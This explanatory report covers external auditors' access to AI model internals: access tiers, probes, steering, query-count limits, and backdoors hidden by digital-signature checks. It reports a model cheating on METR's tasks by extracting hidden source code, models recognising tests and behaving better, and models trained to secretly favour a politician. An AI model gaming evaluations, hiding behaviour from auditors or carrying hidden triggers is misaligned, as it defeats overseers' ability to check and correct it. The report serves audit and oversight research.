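# White-box access to AI models for external auditors and regulators

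## What an AI audit is and what can be seen inside a model

An AI audit is a structured check, by someone other than the developer, of whether an AI model or the company that built it meets a stated claim or standard. The claim may be narrow (a hiring tool selects men and women at similar rates) or broad (a chatbot gives no real help to someone building a weapon). In most audits of commercial models, the auditor has worked from the outside, sending the model questions and judging its answers. White-box access also lets the auditor read the numbers inside the model, compute with them and change them. Auditors have asked for it for several years, and developers have granted it sparingly.

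### Who audits, and for whom

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. Evaluation measures a property of a model or a company. Verification confirms whether a particular claim is true. An audit uses either or both to assure other people that a claim is accurate or that a standard has been met. For example, a biology test is an evaluation, and its score becomes part of an audit when an outsider compares it with the limit the developer promised to respect.

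*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) sorts auditors by who hires them. An internal auditor belongs to the organisation under review, an external auditor works for it under contract, and a third-party auditor has no such contract and may be a regulator, a journalist or a non-profit. Writers on the most capable models mostly use "third-party" for anyone outside the company, paid or unpaid.

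Few private evaluators test those models. Brundage and colleagues name METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular, which often specialise. SecureBio tests for dangerous knowledge of biology, and Apollo tests for models that deceive or work covertly against their developers. Some evaluators' researchers now work inside the companies. Anthropic gave six METR researchers access close to that of its own staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch story.

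Governments have their own testers, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. An international network of such institutes also runs joint tests, though members' roles differ widely. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of a 2025 exercise on AI agents. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing. Kenya's institute wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the reviewers found no record of a Kenyan team running a model.

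Regulators more often require audits than perform them. New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, and the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to undergo an independent audit every year. Academics and journalists also audit on their own initiative, sometimes without telling the company, in which case they can see only what any customer can. Cen and Alur credit such audits with exposing possible discrimination in criminal-justice and facial-recognition software.

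Users, insurers, investors, legislators and public agencies buying software rely on audit results, and none of them can inspect a model themselves. Developers have an interest too, since a credible outside finding may win them customers. In September 2026, executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

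Developers run many of the same tests themselves, and in some ways run them better, because their staff know how they trained the model, can use versions without safety filters, and can keep testing for as long as the company allows. But the company wants to release the model, and it chooses which results to publish. Outside evaluators bring fresh expertise and have less incentive to overlook problems, but they get less access and time. NPR reports that SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test the Astra model before release and cut down its plans to fit, but received four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

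### The error that matters most

An audit can report a problem the model does not have, which is a false positive, or miss one it does have, which is a false negative. In tests for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, a false negative is a capability that exists but stays undetected (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026). A developer that trusts a false negative may release the model without the safeguards it needs.

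The argument over access is mainly about this error, because a failure is easier to check than a finding of no failure. An auditor who finds a failure can give the developer the input that caused it, and the developer can run it again. If the auditor finds nothing, there is no such input to rerun, and the model could be sound or could have a flaw the auditor missed. For instance, after testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, Apollo stated that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than in the models it used for comparison (summarized in Apollo Research's *Scheming research*). How reassuring that is depends on how often the same tests would miss a model that does scheme.

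Suppose ten in every hundred models have a dangerous flaw. An audit that catches six of the ten and raises no false alarms passes 94 models, four of which are dangerous. A better audit that catches nine of the ten passes 91 models, one of which is dangerous, but its clean reports have the same wording as the first audit's.

Cen and Alur describe audits in statistical terms. Under a presumption of compliance, the auditor assumes that the model meets the standard and drops the assumption only if the evidence against it is strong enough. The false negative rate is the probability that the auditor clears a model that breaks the standard. Weak evidence favours the developer under this rule, so the developer has little reason to hand over more. Cen and Alur note that a law could reverse the presumption, which would require the developer to supply the evidence.

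False positives matter too, especially to anyone who would ban a model because of a test result. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites Righetti's argument that a model that cannot pass a dangerous-capability test is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes may still be harmless, since a model that can answer questions about biology may not be able to help a novice make a weapon. The first claim holds only if the testers tried hard enough to bring out the model's full abilities. Unknown prompting tricks or added tools may reveal abilities the testers missed, so *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025) recommends treating the results as lower bounds.

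### From text to the next token

A language model takes in text and returns a score for every piece of text that might come next. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list. The model turns each token into a long row of numbers and passes the rows through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by fixed numbers, adds up the products and applies a simple rule to the sums, such as replacing negative values with zero. Layers also mix the rows, so that the row for the last word depends on the words before it.

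A model's weights are the numbers its layers multiply their inputs by. Training sets the weights, and after that they stay the same whatever the user types. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports experiments on models including Llama 70B, which has roughly 70 billion weights. Activations are the numbers the layers compute as they process an input, and they change with every input.

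At the end of the stack, the model produces one raw score, called a logit, for each token on the list. To get probabilities, the software raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the sum of all the results. If the list had only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The software usually draws one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the computation again for the next one. An ordinary user sees only the tokens drawn.

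### A network small enough to compute by hand

The same quantities appear in a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

y = x1 + 100·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.99)

The max(0, …) part is a hidden unit with value h, called "hidden" only because it sits between the input and the output. At (0.25, 0.25), the inputs add up to 0.5, and subtracting 1.99 leaves −1.49. That is negative, so h is 0 and y is 0.25. At (1, 1), the inputs add up to 2, so h is 2 − 1.99 = 0.01 and y is 1 + 100 × 0.01 = 2.

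The network has five weights. Two 1s multiply the inputs to the hidden unit, which then adds −1.99. Engineers call this constant a bias, but it counts as a weight here because training sets it too. The 100 multiplies h, and another 1 multiplies x1 on the direct path to y. A language model has many more of the same parts, and y would be one of its logits.

A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one of the other numbers changes. At (0.25, 0.25), a small increase in x1 raises y by the same amount, so the gradient with respect to x1 is 1. A small change in x2 does not change y. At (1, 1), the hidden unit is on and multiplies every change by 100, so lowering x1 from 1 to 0.999 lowers y from 2 to 1.899.

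| Quantity | Kind | At (0.25, 0.25) | At (1, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, −1.99, 100, 1 | weights | the same | the same |
| x1 + x2 − 1.99 | activation, before the cut at zero | −1.49 | 0.01 |
| h | activation | 0 | 0.01 |
| y | output | 0.25 | 2 |
| change in y per unit of x1 | gradient | 1 | 101 |
| change in y per unit of x2 | gradient | 0 | 100 |

Suppose the developer claims that y never exceeds 1. An auditor who tests (0.25, 0.25) and many points like it will wrongly agree, because the hidden unit stays at 0 except in a tiny corner next to (1, 1). This error is a false negative.

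Gradients also drive training. The software measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out how that error would change with each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Fine-tuning continues this process on a finished model, using examples that someone has picked. If the single example is (1, 1), with 1 as the desired output and half the squared error as the measure, one step of size 0.0001 moves the two input weights from 1 to 0.99 and the bias from −1.99 to −2.00. The hidden unit now receives −0.02 and switches off, and the output at (1, 1) falls to 0.9999. Training only on (0.25, 0.25) would never change the hidden unit, because every gradient that runs through it is zero there.

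*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites work in which fine-tuning a language model on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid its safety training. An auditor can do the same to find out what a model could still do if somebody removed its restraints.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's activations. To build one, a researcher runs the model on examples with known answers (true statements and lies, for instance), records the activations and trains the classifier to tell the two groups apart. In the toy network, the rule "h is greater than 0" would serve as a probe for inputs in the corner. Goyal and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any small network trained on whatever the auditor can get, including plain outputs.

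To show what a probe might add, Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. With queries alone, the auditor can only look for pandering in the chatbot's answers. With access to the activations, the auditor can test whether any classifier can tell from them if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If none can, the model has nothing to base the pandering on. The reasoning is sound, but that result would be rare in practice, because the user's own words enter the model as activations and a decent probe will usually find the claim there. Finding it doesn't show that the model panders, since a model may carry information without using it.

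Steering is one way to find out. It means changing activations while the model runs, without changing the weights, and observing the effect on the output. In the toy network, holding h at 0.01 when the input is (0.25, 0.25) raises y from 0.25 to 1.25. Holding h at 0 when the input is (1, 1) lowers y from 2 to 1. In a language model, researchers typically add a chosen row of numbers to a layer's activations or subtract one from them.

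*igor ivanov's shortform* quotes a case from the system card, a kind of safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo's testers found no egregious misalignment. But because the model said so often that it was probably being tested, they thought they could learn little about its alignment without many more experiments. Anthropic's own tests included "inhibiting internal representations of evaluation awareness". From that description, this appears to be steering, meaning that staff turned down the model's internal signs of recognising a test.

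### The dispute over access

How much of this outsiders should be able to see and change has been disputed since 2023 and 2024. Charnock and colleagues trace one line of proposals through Bucknall and Trager, who in 2023 called for interfaces that would let researchers study a model in depth while the developer kept control of it. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and asked for access to weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning, along with documents and data about how the developer made the model. Later that year, Cen and Alur argued that any meaningful audit requires at least the ability to send queries, that some questions require more access, and that access to the entire development process is often unnecessary. Developers object that deeper access could expose trade secrets and private data, or help someone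 steal the model. In May 2026, Apollo Research renewed the call for white-box access, arguing that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. In November, Goyal and colleagues still described the matter as unresolved, and thought both sides had neglected the question of how many queries and how much computing power an auditor needs.

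## Levels of access, from queries to weights

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "white-box access" to mean different things. One supporter may mean a copy of the weights on an auditor's computer, while another means an interface that returns some activations. Such terms come from software testing. Casper and colleagues adapted them to AI, and several later papers start from their definitions.

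With black-box access, an auditor writes inputs and studies the model's outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals, such as token probabilities, some activations, or input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model). White-box access covers the whole system, including weights, activations and gradients, and allows fine-tuning. Outside-the-box access means information about the model, including its training data, source code, documentation, deployment details and the results of the developer's own tests. It is independent of the other three, since an auditor could have access to all the code but not the weights.

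Casper and colleagues also define "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any computation on the model indirectly but cannot copy the weights. They say it otherwise permits every technique that white-box access does. Other writers often call this white-box too. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with AVERI, where Brundage works, suggests that the sensitive parts of an evaluation could take place in isolated environments. So a developer who rejects white-box access because the weights might leave its computers may be objecting to a kind of access the auditor did not request.

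### Where later schemes draw the lines

Cen and Alur sort access by the part of the development process an auditor can examine: the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its architecture without the weights) or the trained model. Only the trained model determines behavior, because the same data and procedure can produce many different models. From the other parts, an auditor can learn about the developer's decisions. Around 2017, for instance, Facebook's news feed ranking gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, and the public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the ranking objective could have asked about the weighting years earlier.

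Cen and Alur define white-box access to include the weights, the training procedure and the source code, though usually not the training data. Casper and colleagues classify the procedure and the code as outside-the-box access. An auditor who can compute every gradient but has never seen the training code therefore has de facto white-box access under Casper and colleagues' scheme, but does not have white-box access under Cen and Alur's.

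Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels by how much confidence an audit can give, and match each to the access it needs. At the first level, the auditor spends weeks or a few months querying several versions of a model, sees its logits, and takes most of the company's statements on trust. An audit at the second level lasts months and adds grey-box access, internal documents and staff interviews, so the auditor can rerun some of the company's own tests. The third level gives white-box access to all the company's models over several years. The fourth adds tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections, and is meant to catch a company that is actively deceiving its auditors. With "very high uncertainty", they estimate that an audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 at the first level, $1 million or more at the second, and several million dollars a year at the third and fourth. Access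 to one model's weights would not meet the third level, because the company's riskiest system may be one the auditor doesn't know about.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the previous level.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
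| AL1 | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; the model's written reasoning; safety filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; system prompt; brief statements about internal tests; description of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data; control over how the software picks tokens; token probabilities; the safety filters' responses | Internal test methods; settings for tools and data connections | At least 20 business days |
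| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits; fine-tuning with the auditor's own loss function (the measure of error that training reduces); direct access to the safety filters | Make-up of the training data; full internal test reports and transcripts; filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or for releases that depend on the result. They also match the levels to the standards in the EU's Code of Practice, and consider AL2 clearly feasible for developers to provide.

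The levels do not quite match the usual terms. Charnock and colleagues call AL2 grey-box and list internal activations among the grey-box methods, but they leave activations out of AL2. An auditor at AL2 might therefore be able to fine-tune the model but not to train a probe on its activations. The time column is also demanding. A developer that gives outsiders only one week falls short even of AL1, which is meant as the minimum, whatever else it provides.

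### What each technique needs

Auditors planning a test care less about the label than about the permission they need, so the table gives the smallest permission that lets them carry out each technique directly. The labels follow Casper and colleagues, except that probes are listed as grey-box. Casper and colleagues class the study of a model's internals as de facto white-box, but a probe needs only some activations, which fits their definition of grey-box.

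| Technique | What the auditor does | Least access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | Sends inputs and judges the answers | Queries (black-box) |
| Token probabilities | Measures how likely the model was to give an answer it did not give | Probabilities or logits (grey-box) |
| Gradient-guided input search | Uses gradients to find inputs that make the model fail | Gradients (de facto white-box) |
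| Probes | Trains a classifier on activations from examples with known answers | Activations, to read (grey-box) |
| Steering | Alters activations during a run and watches the output | Activations, to change (de facto white-box) |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on chosen examples | A training interface (de facto white-box) |
| Reading weights | Analyses the weights, or takes a copy | Computation on the weights (de facto white-box); copying needs full white-box access |

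Token probabilities reduce the number of answers an auditor needs to sample. If a model refuses a dangerous request 999 times in 1,000 and otherwise begins its answer with "Sure", an auditor who samples 1,000 answers has about a 37 per cent chance of never seeing that word. With token probabilities, the auditor sends the request once and sees that "Sure" has a probability of 0.001. They help less with long answers, because the auditor has to calculate the probability of each particular text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, and a harmful answer can take many forms. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer short of time could partly compensate by offering token probabilities, since evaluators would need fewer samples for a statistically solid result.

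In gradient-guided search on a language model, the auditor picks an output the model should never produce and looks for an input that raises that output's score. In each round, the auditor computes how the score would change with the numbers that represent each input token, uses this to shortlist replacement tokens that should raise the score, tries them and keeps the best.

Auditors who can only query a model can still estimate its gradients. In the two-input network described earlier, querying (1, 1) and (0.999, 1) returns 2 and 1.899, and dividing the difference by 0.001 gives the gradient for the first input, 101. But this method needs an extra query for each input, while a single gradient calculation covers them all, and words can't be changed by such small amounts. Auditors can also use an open model's gradients to find an input that makes it fail, then try that input on the closed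 model. This requires an open model that is similar enough to the closed one, but Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were found this way.

### Cases the labels fit badly

Reasoning models produce a chain of thought, the text in which they work through a problem before giving a final answer. Charnock and colleagues count access to the raw chain of thought as black-box. Brundage and colleagues call it grey-box in an appendix, although they include it in their first assurance level and grey-box access begins only at the second. Black-box seems right, because the chain consists of tokens the model has output, and reading it exposes no activations or probabilities. Editing the chain requires a separate permission, which standard black-box access does not include. Apollo, working with OpenAI, edited o3's reasoning to see whether its behaviour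 would change.

Charnock and colleagues classify access to a helpful-only model as black-box, while Brundage and colleagues' appendix classifies it as "outside-the-box", alongside source code and training data. The labels describe how far into a model an auditor can see, but a helpful-only model is a different version of the model, and an auditor might get anything from queries to full weights for it. Tests on it measure what the model could do if its restraints failed, not how the released product behaves.

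The schemes differ most in how they classify fine-tuning interfaces. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning as de facto white-box, Brundage and colleagues' appendix puts custom fine-tuning outside the box, and Cen and Alur place it between queries and weights. Charnock and colleagues call it grey-box if the auditor supplies only the data and white-box if the auditor also sets the loss function. In all these schemes, the auditor uploads examples, the developer's machines compute the gradients and change the weights, and the auditor gets back a new model to query. This process may change every weight, but the auditor doesn't see them. Control over the loss function matters because it lets the auditor, for example, train the model to stop refusing while penalising any other change in its answers. If the developer screens the uploaded examples and rejects harmful data, the auditor can't run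 the test it most wants to run.

An endpoint with a steering switch does not fit clearly into any of the schemes. The developer finds a direction in the model's activations, such as one linked to recognising a test, and lets the auditor turn it down. The auditor sees only text, as with black-box access, but the switch changes the activations that produce it. This is useful and quite safe for the developer. Its weakness is that the developer chooses the direction, layer and strength, and the auditor cannot check that the switch does what the developer says it does.

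The last case is an interface that returns full gradients while the weights stay on the developer's machines. Casper and colleagues would call it de facto white-box, and *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a "de facto glass-box" version that runs on specially protected hardware. An auditor could do nearly everything in the table with it, but the weights might not stay secret. In the two-input network, the gradient with respect to x2 at (1, 1) is 100, which is also one of the network's five weights. Casper and colleagues say that banning the sharing of weights is neither necessary nor sufficient for security, because a small subset of weights probably reveals little, while certain combinations of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct the rest.

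Because of cases like these, a reader who learns only that an audit was "grey-box" knows little about it. It would be more useful to know which version of the model the auditor had, which internal values they could read or change, and for how long.

### What evaluators have asked for

In May 2026, Apollo and AVERI asked for outside evaluators to have, at a minimum, the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning access, versions of the model with fewer safety measures, all relevant tools, and the model's internal activations. If a developer has used steering to make a model less aware of being tested, they want evaluators to have an endpoint that does the same.

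The list covers less access than the paper's title suggests, because it includes neither gradients nor weights. Casper and colleagues would class much of it as black-box or grey-box access, with fine-tuning as the main exception.

Apollo and AVERI add a parity rule under which external evaluators should get access functionally equivalent to what the company's internal evaluations relied on. The company can refuse if it shows that the access is unnecessary, or that an alternative would allow equally good evaluations for loss of control (AI systems operating without anyone able to control them). Under this rule, Anthropic would have had to give its outside testers an equivalent of the steering it used on Claude Opus 4.6.

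The rule has practical advantages. Nobody has to settle what "white-box" means, the standard rises as developers' own methods improve, and a company can't easily call a technique useless after relying on it. But the rule requires nothing of a developer that never looks inside its own models, which is presumably why Apollo and AVERI also set a minimum. Outsiders also have to know what the internal testers used, so they need outside-the-box information before they can claim any other access. Apollo has an interest in the rule, since it carries out such evaluations and would benefit from better conditions.

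Others have proposed different criteria for access. According to Charnock and colleagues, the AI Evaluator Forum, which is behind the AEF-1 standard, recommends giving evaluators fine-tuning access whenever users have it. This is a much lower bar because it only matches what customers get. Brundage and colleagues want auditors eventually to have access comparable to that of a company's trusted engineers. They also complain about problems that no level of access addresses, such as very low query limits and developers updating a model halfway through its evaluation.

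### What evaluators received in two cases

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol by querying it through an API. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently without the usual safety restrictions) and the raw chain of thought. It also supplied a setup guide for its Codex coding software, updated its answers to a METR questionnaire about risk, and told METR about incidents inside the company. METR's list of what it received does not include activations, gradients or fine-tuning. In the terms used by Charnock and colleagues, this is black-box access with some added information. The depth of access had changed little since GPT-5 in 2025, when the most any outside evaluator got was an API with the filters off and a helpful-only or base model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025).

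METR's most visible difficulty was deciding how to score cheating. It tried to estimate how long a task, in human working time, the model can complete half the time, but the model kept cheating, in one case by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. Deeper access, such as to the model's activations, might have helped explain why it cheated, but METR would still have had to decide how to score the cheating.

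Access mattered more for what METR could say about later models. METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and would probably catch worse. If a future model shows less misbehaviour, it may be better behaved or better at hiding it. METR says that finding out which would require deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

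In exchange for confidential information, METR also had to get its post approved by OpenAI's communications and legal teams. METR says it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review was about confidentiality, and that it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. Under such terms, a developer that shares more in confidence can suppress more of the evaluator's findings.

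Time limited the external testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* lists the UK AI Security Institute and Apollo as third-party testers of the model's alignment. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list that miclchen compiled with an AI model's help and spot-checked, reports that the institute got an early snapshot on Monday 22 September 2025 and that Anthropic released the model on Monday 29 September. That left five working days before the launch, a quarter of the 20 that AL1 requires. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that the evaluators had less than a week and in another that they had one week. According to miclchen, Anthropic described the arrangement as "fairly short notice".

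Evaluators had different amounts of time with other models on the list. METR received GPT-5 four weeks before its release and spent three weeks evaluating it. The UK institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. The list includes only cases with a published duration, so it may not be typical, but it gives no sign that evaluators got more time as models improved.

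Deeper access is also less useful when deadlines are short. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new methods or rerun failed tests, and that they typically need more time to use additional forms of access. A team with three working days, as the UK institute had with Opus 4.6, might learn more from ordinary queries and tests it had already built than from a probe it would first have to train and check.

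## Why a finite number of queries can miss a hidden flaw

The argument that queries alone cannot support a rigorous audit is based on the claims that some flaws appear only on rare inputs, that an auditor can try only so many inputs, and that the auditor does not know which inputs trigger the flaws. If so, a clean report may mean only that nobody tried an input that triggers a flaw. Casper and colleagues argue that a model accepts too many inputs for anyone to cover, so auditors use rules of thumb to pick relevant ones and miss failures outside typical tests, such as backdoors (behaviour that someone has planted in a model and tied to a secret trigger).

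A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^94 possible prompts of 20 tokens, so an auditor can test only a tiny fraction of them. Whether those tests find a flaw depends on how rare it is and whether the auditor can guess where to look, and both vary from flaw to flaw.

### What a run of clean answers shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, and an auditor draws n inputs at random. The chance that none of them triggers a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. That chance drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So if n independent queries produce no failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

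After 1,000 queries with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent. After 10,000, it is 0.03 per cent, but at that rate a product that answers ten million questions a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. The formula also gives the number of queries an auditor needs to find a flaw. Srivastava (2026) calculates in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* that if one input in a thousand triggers the flaw, an auditor needs 2,996 queries for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance.

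The bound holds only for the mix of inputs the auditor sampled from. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car tested on data with very little snow and sold to someone who lives where it snows all the time. The formal version compares two models that behave identically except on trigger inputs, where one of them does harm. Let ε be the share of triggers among test inputs, δ their share in real use, L the extra harm on a trigger (between 0 and 1) and m the number of test queries. Whatever method the auditor uses to estimate the risk in real use, the average error is at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m for at least one of the two models. For example, if triggers make up one in 10,000 test inputs but one in ten real ones, and L is 1, a thousand queries leave an average error of at least 0.022, while the true risks of the two models differ by 0.1.

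Srivastava also proves that a probe on the model's activations can get around this, however rare the triggers were in testing. The proof assumes that the auditor knows how accurate the probe is and has a sample of inputs from real use. The result depends mostly on the second assumption. Suppose a probe catches 90 per cent of triggers and wrongly flags 10 per cent of other inputs. To estimate the risk to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence, the theorem requires about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many test inputs. An auditor who can score the harm could instead run the model on about 740 inputs from real use and average the scores, without a probe. That figure follows from the same inequality the proof uses.

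Averages take less work to audit than rare flaws, especially if the developer helps. *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) studies audits in which the model's owner does most of the computing and the auditor checks the results. To detect a discrepancy of size g, the auditor needs a number of records that grows as 1/g² but has to run the model on only about 1/g of them. At g = 0.01, that means 10,000 records and 100 runs, ignoring constant factors. A "gray-box" version needs only about 1/g records, but it gives the auditor access to the random numbers behind a data generator, while the model itself stays closed. Detecting a discrepancy of one in a million would still take about a million runs.

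### Searching the toy network

In the two-input network from the first section, y = x1 + 100·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1.99), and the developer claims that y never exceeds 1. The hidden unit turns on only where x1 + x2 is above 1.99. Within the square of allowed inputs, this region is a triangle in one corner with two sides of length 0.01, so its area is 0.01 × 0.01 / 2 = 0.00005. The claim fails in about 99 per cent of the triangle and holds everywhere else.

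On average, one random query in 20,000 lands in the triangle, so an auditor needs about 60,000 queries for a 95 per cent chance of at least one hit. After 1,000 queries, the chance of having missed it is still 95 per cent.

An auditor who reads the weights finds the triangle at once. The unit adds the two inputs and subtracts 1.99. The inputs add up to at most 2, at (1, 1), where the other weights give y = 2. One query at (1, 1) confirms this. The query is worth making because, as Cen and Alur point out, a result obtained by querying can be attributed to the model definitively, while evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive.

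Gradients are less reliable. At (0.25, 0.25), the hidden unit is off, so the gradient of y points only along x1. An auditor who follows it raises x1 to 1, leaves x2 at 0.25 and gets y = 1, exactly the developer's limit. The activation h doesn't help either, because its gradient is also 0. But the unit's value before the cut at zero is −1.49, and it rises by 1 for each unit increase in either input. Following that gradient leads to (1, 1), where the value reaches 0.01 and the unit switches on. An interface that returned activations only after the cut would omit this value.

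| Search method | What the auditor needs | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random queries | Queries | About 60,000 queries for a 95% chance |
| Following the gradient of y from random starting points | Gradients, or a few extra queries per start to estimate them | About 300 starts for a 95% chance |
| Trying the four corners of the square | Queries | 4 queries, certain to succeed |
| Following the gradient of the unit's value before the cut | That value and its gradient | 1 start, certain to succeed |
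| Reading the weights | Weights | No search, 1 query to confirm |

The search uses 300 starts because following the gradient of y changes only x1. A run therefore succeeds only if x2 happens to start above 0.99, which it does one time in a hundred.

The toy example makes internal access look more useful than it would be in a large model. In such a model, a unit's value before the cut depends on earlier units that may themselves be off, and there are too many units for an auditor to follow each one. Nobody can understand a language model's weights just by looking at them.

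### Choosing queries instead of drawing them

The most obvious reply to the argument is that testers don't have to choose queries at random. In the corners row of the table, four well-chosen queries did better than 60,000 random ones, and any competent tester would try extreme values early. Testing every corner becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, since a model with 25 yes/no inputs already has more than 33 million corners, but testers have other ways to choose queries.

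In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained eight small models on data from a stroke trial, planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, and had GPT-6 Astra audit each copy three times. Astra could examine a copy only by writing code that called it for predictions. Some copies predicted too little risk for a subgroup of patients, some reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and some had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the task, which used no language model, found all 24 flaws.

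This is good evidence that queries can be useful. In one copy, the planted flaw reversed the effect of being unconscious, so it affected only 1 per cent of patients, yet Astra found it in all three runs. The flaw's rarity among real patients didn't make it harder to find, because an auditor who can invent patients can flip that input and compare the predictions. But the flaws were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. The one Astra missed was the smallest of the reversals.

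The audits also reported 1,089 problems that could be checked, and 60 per cent of these failed a test that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. Most of the reports that failed described real but small effects, while 15 per cent of all 1,089 described something that was not in the model. Access to the weights hardly helped. For the two unaltered neural networks, Astra's written approximation reproduced 95.1 per cent of the variation in predictions with access to the weights and 94.7 per cent without it.

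An auditor querying a language model has much less to guide the search, because the model's inputs are not a list of 25 named variables. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to secretly favour one politician. A set of fixed querying techniques detected nothing until the auditors knew which politician, and even then succeeded at most 17 per cent of the time.

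### Triggers beyond a querier's reach

Choosing queries well only helps if earlier answers or the auditor's own knowledge suggest where the flaw is. Srivastava builds a case where neither does, by scattering the trigger inputs at random with a mathematical function that the auditor does not know. Every query then has the same probability ε of hitting a trigger, however it is chosen, and m queries find one with probability at most mε. A flaw scattered like this is also about as rare in real use as in testing, so its risk is usually small unless someone who knows where the triggers are makes them common in use.

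Cryptography can hide a flaw from an auditor who can only submit queries. In Srivastava's second construction, an input has two parts, x and π, and the model misbehaves only if applying a scrambling function to π gives x. The function is easy to compute forwards, but reversing it requires a secret. An attacker with the secret can find a matching π for any x and trigger the behaviour every time. The auditor can only guess, because the function exists only inside the model. Srivastava notes that the result fails if the auditor can compute the function, since the auditor could then pick any π, compute the matching x and submit the pair. An auditor with the weights could presumably do this, because the model has to contain the function to check the input.

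*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) had already shown how to build a backdoor that is not so easily detected by inspecting the weights. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to get any loan approved by changing a few insignificant digits in the application, without the bank noticing.

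A company can hide a flaw in a model by adding a check for digital signatures. Producing a signature requires a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Nobody can forge a valid signature without the secret key in any feasible amount of time. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. Almost every input fails the check, and the model then behaves normally. If the signature is valid, the check sets the output. To get a loan approved, the company signs the application and writes the signature into the digits that do not matter.

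Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient querier without the key can find even one input on which the altered model differs from the original, however the querier picks the inputs. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help the querier make new ones.

Reading the weights helps an auditor only partly. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check from someone who can read the weights, so the auditor might notice a part of the network that a loan model should not need. But the auditor still cannot produce an input that triggers it, so a developer could dispute the finding. Fine-tuning may not remove the check either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network, adding one layer and modestly increasing its size, so that it computes the same outputs and further gradient training leaves it unchanged.

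### A backdoor that the weights do not reveal

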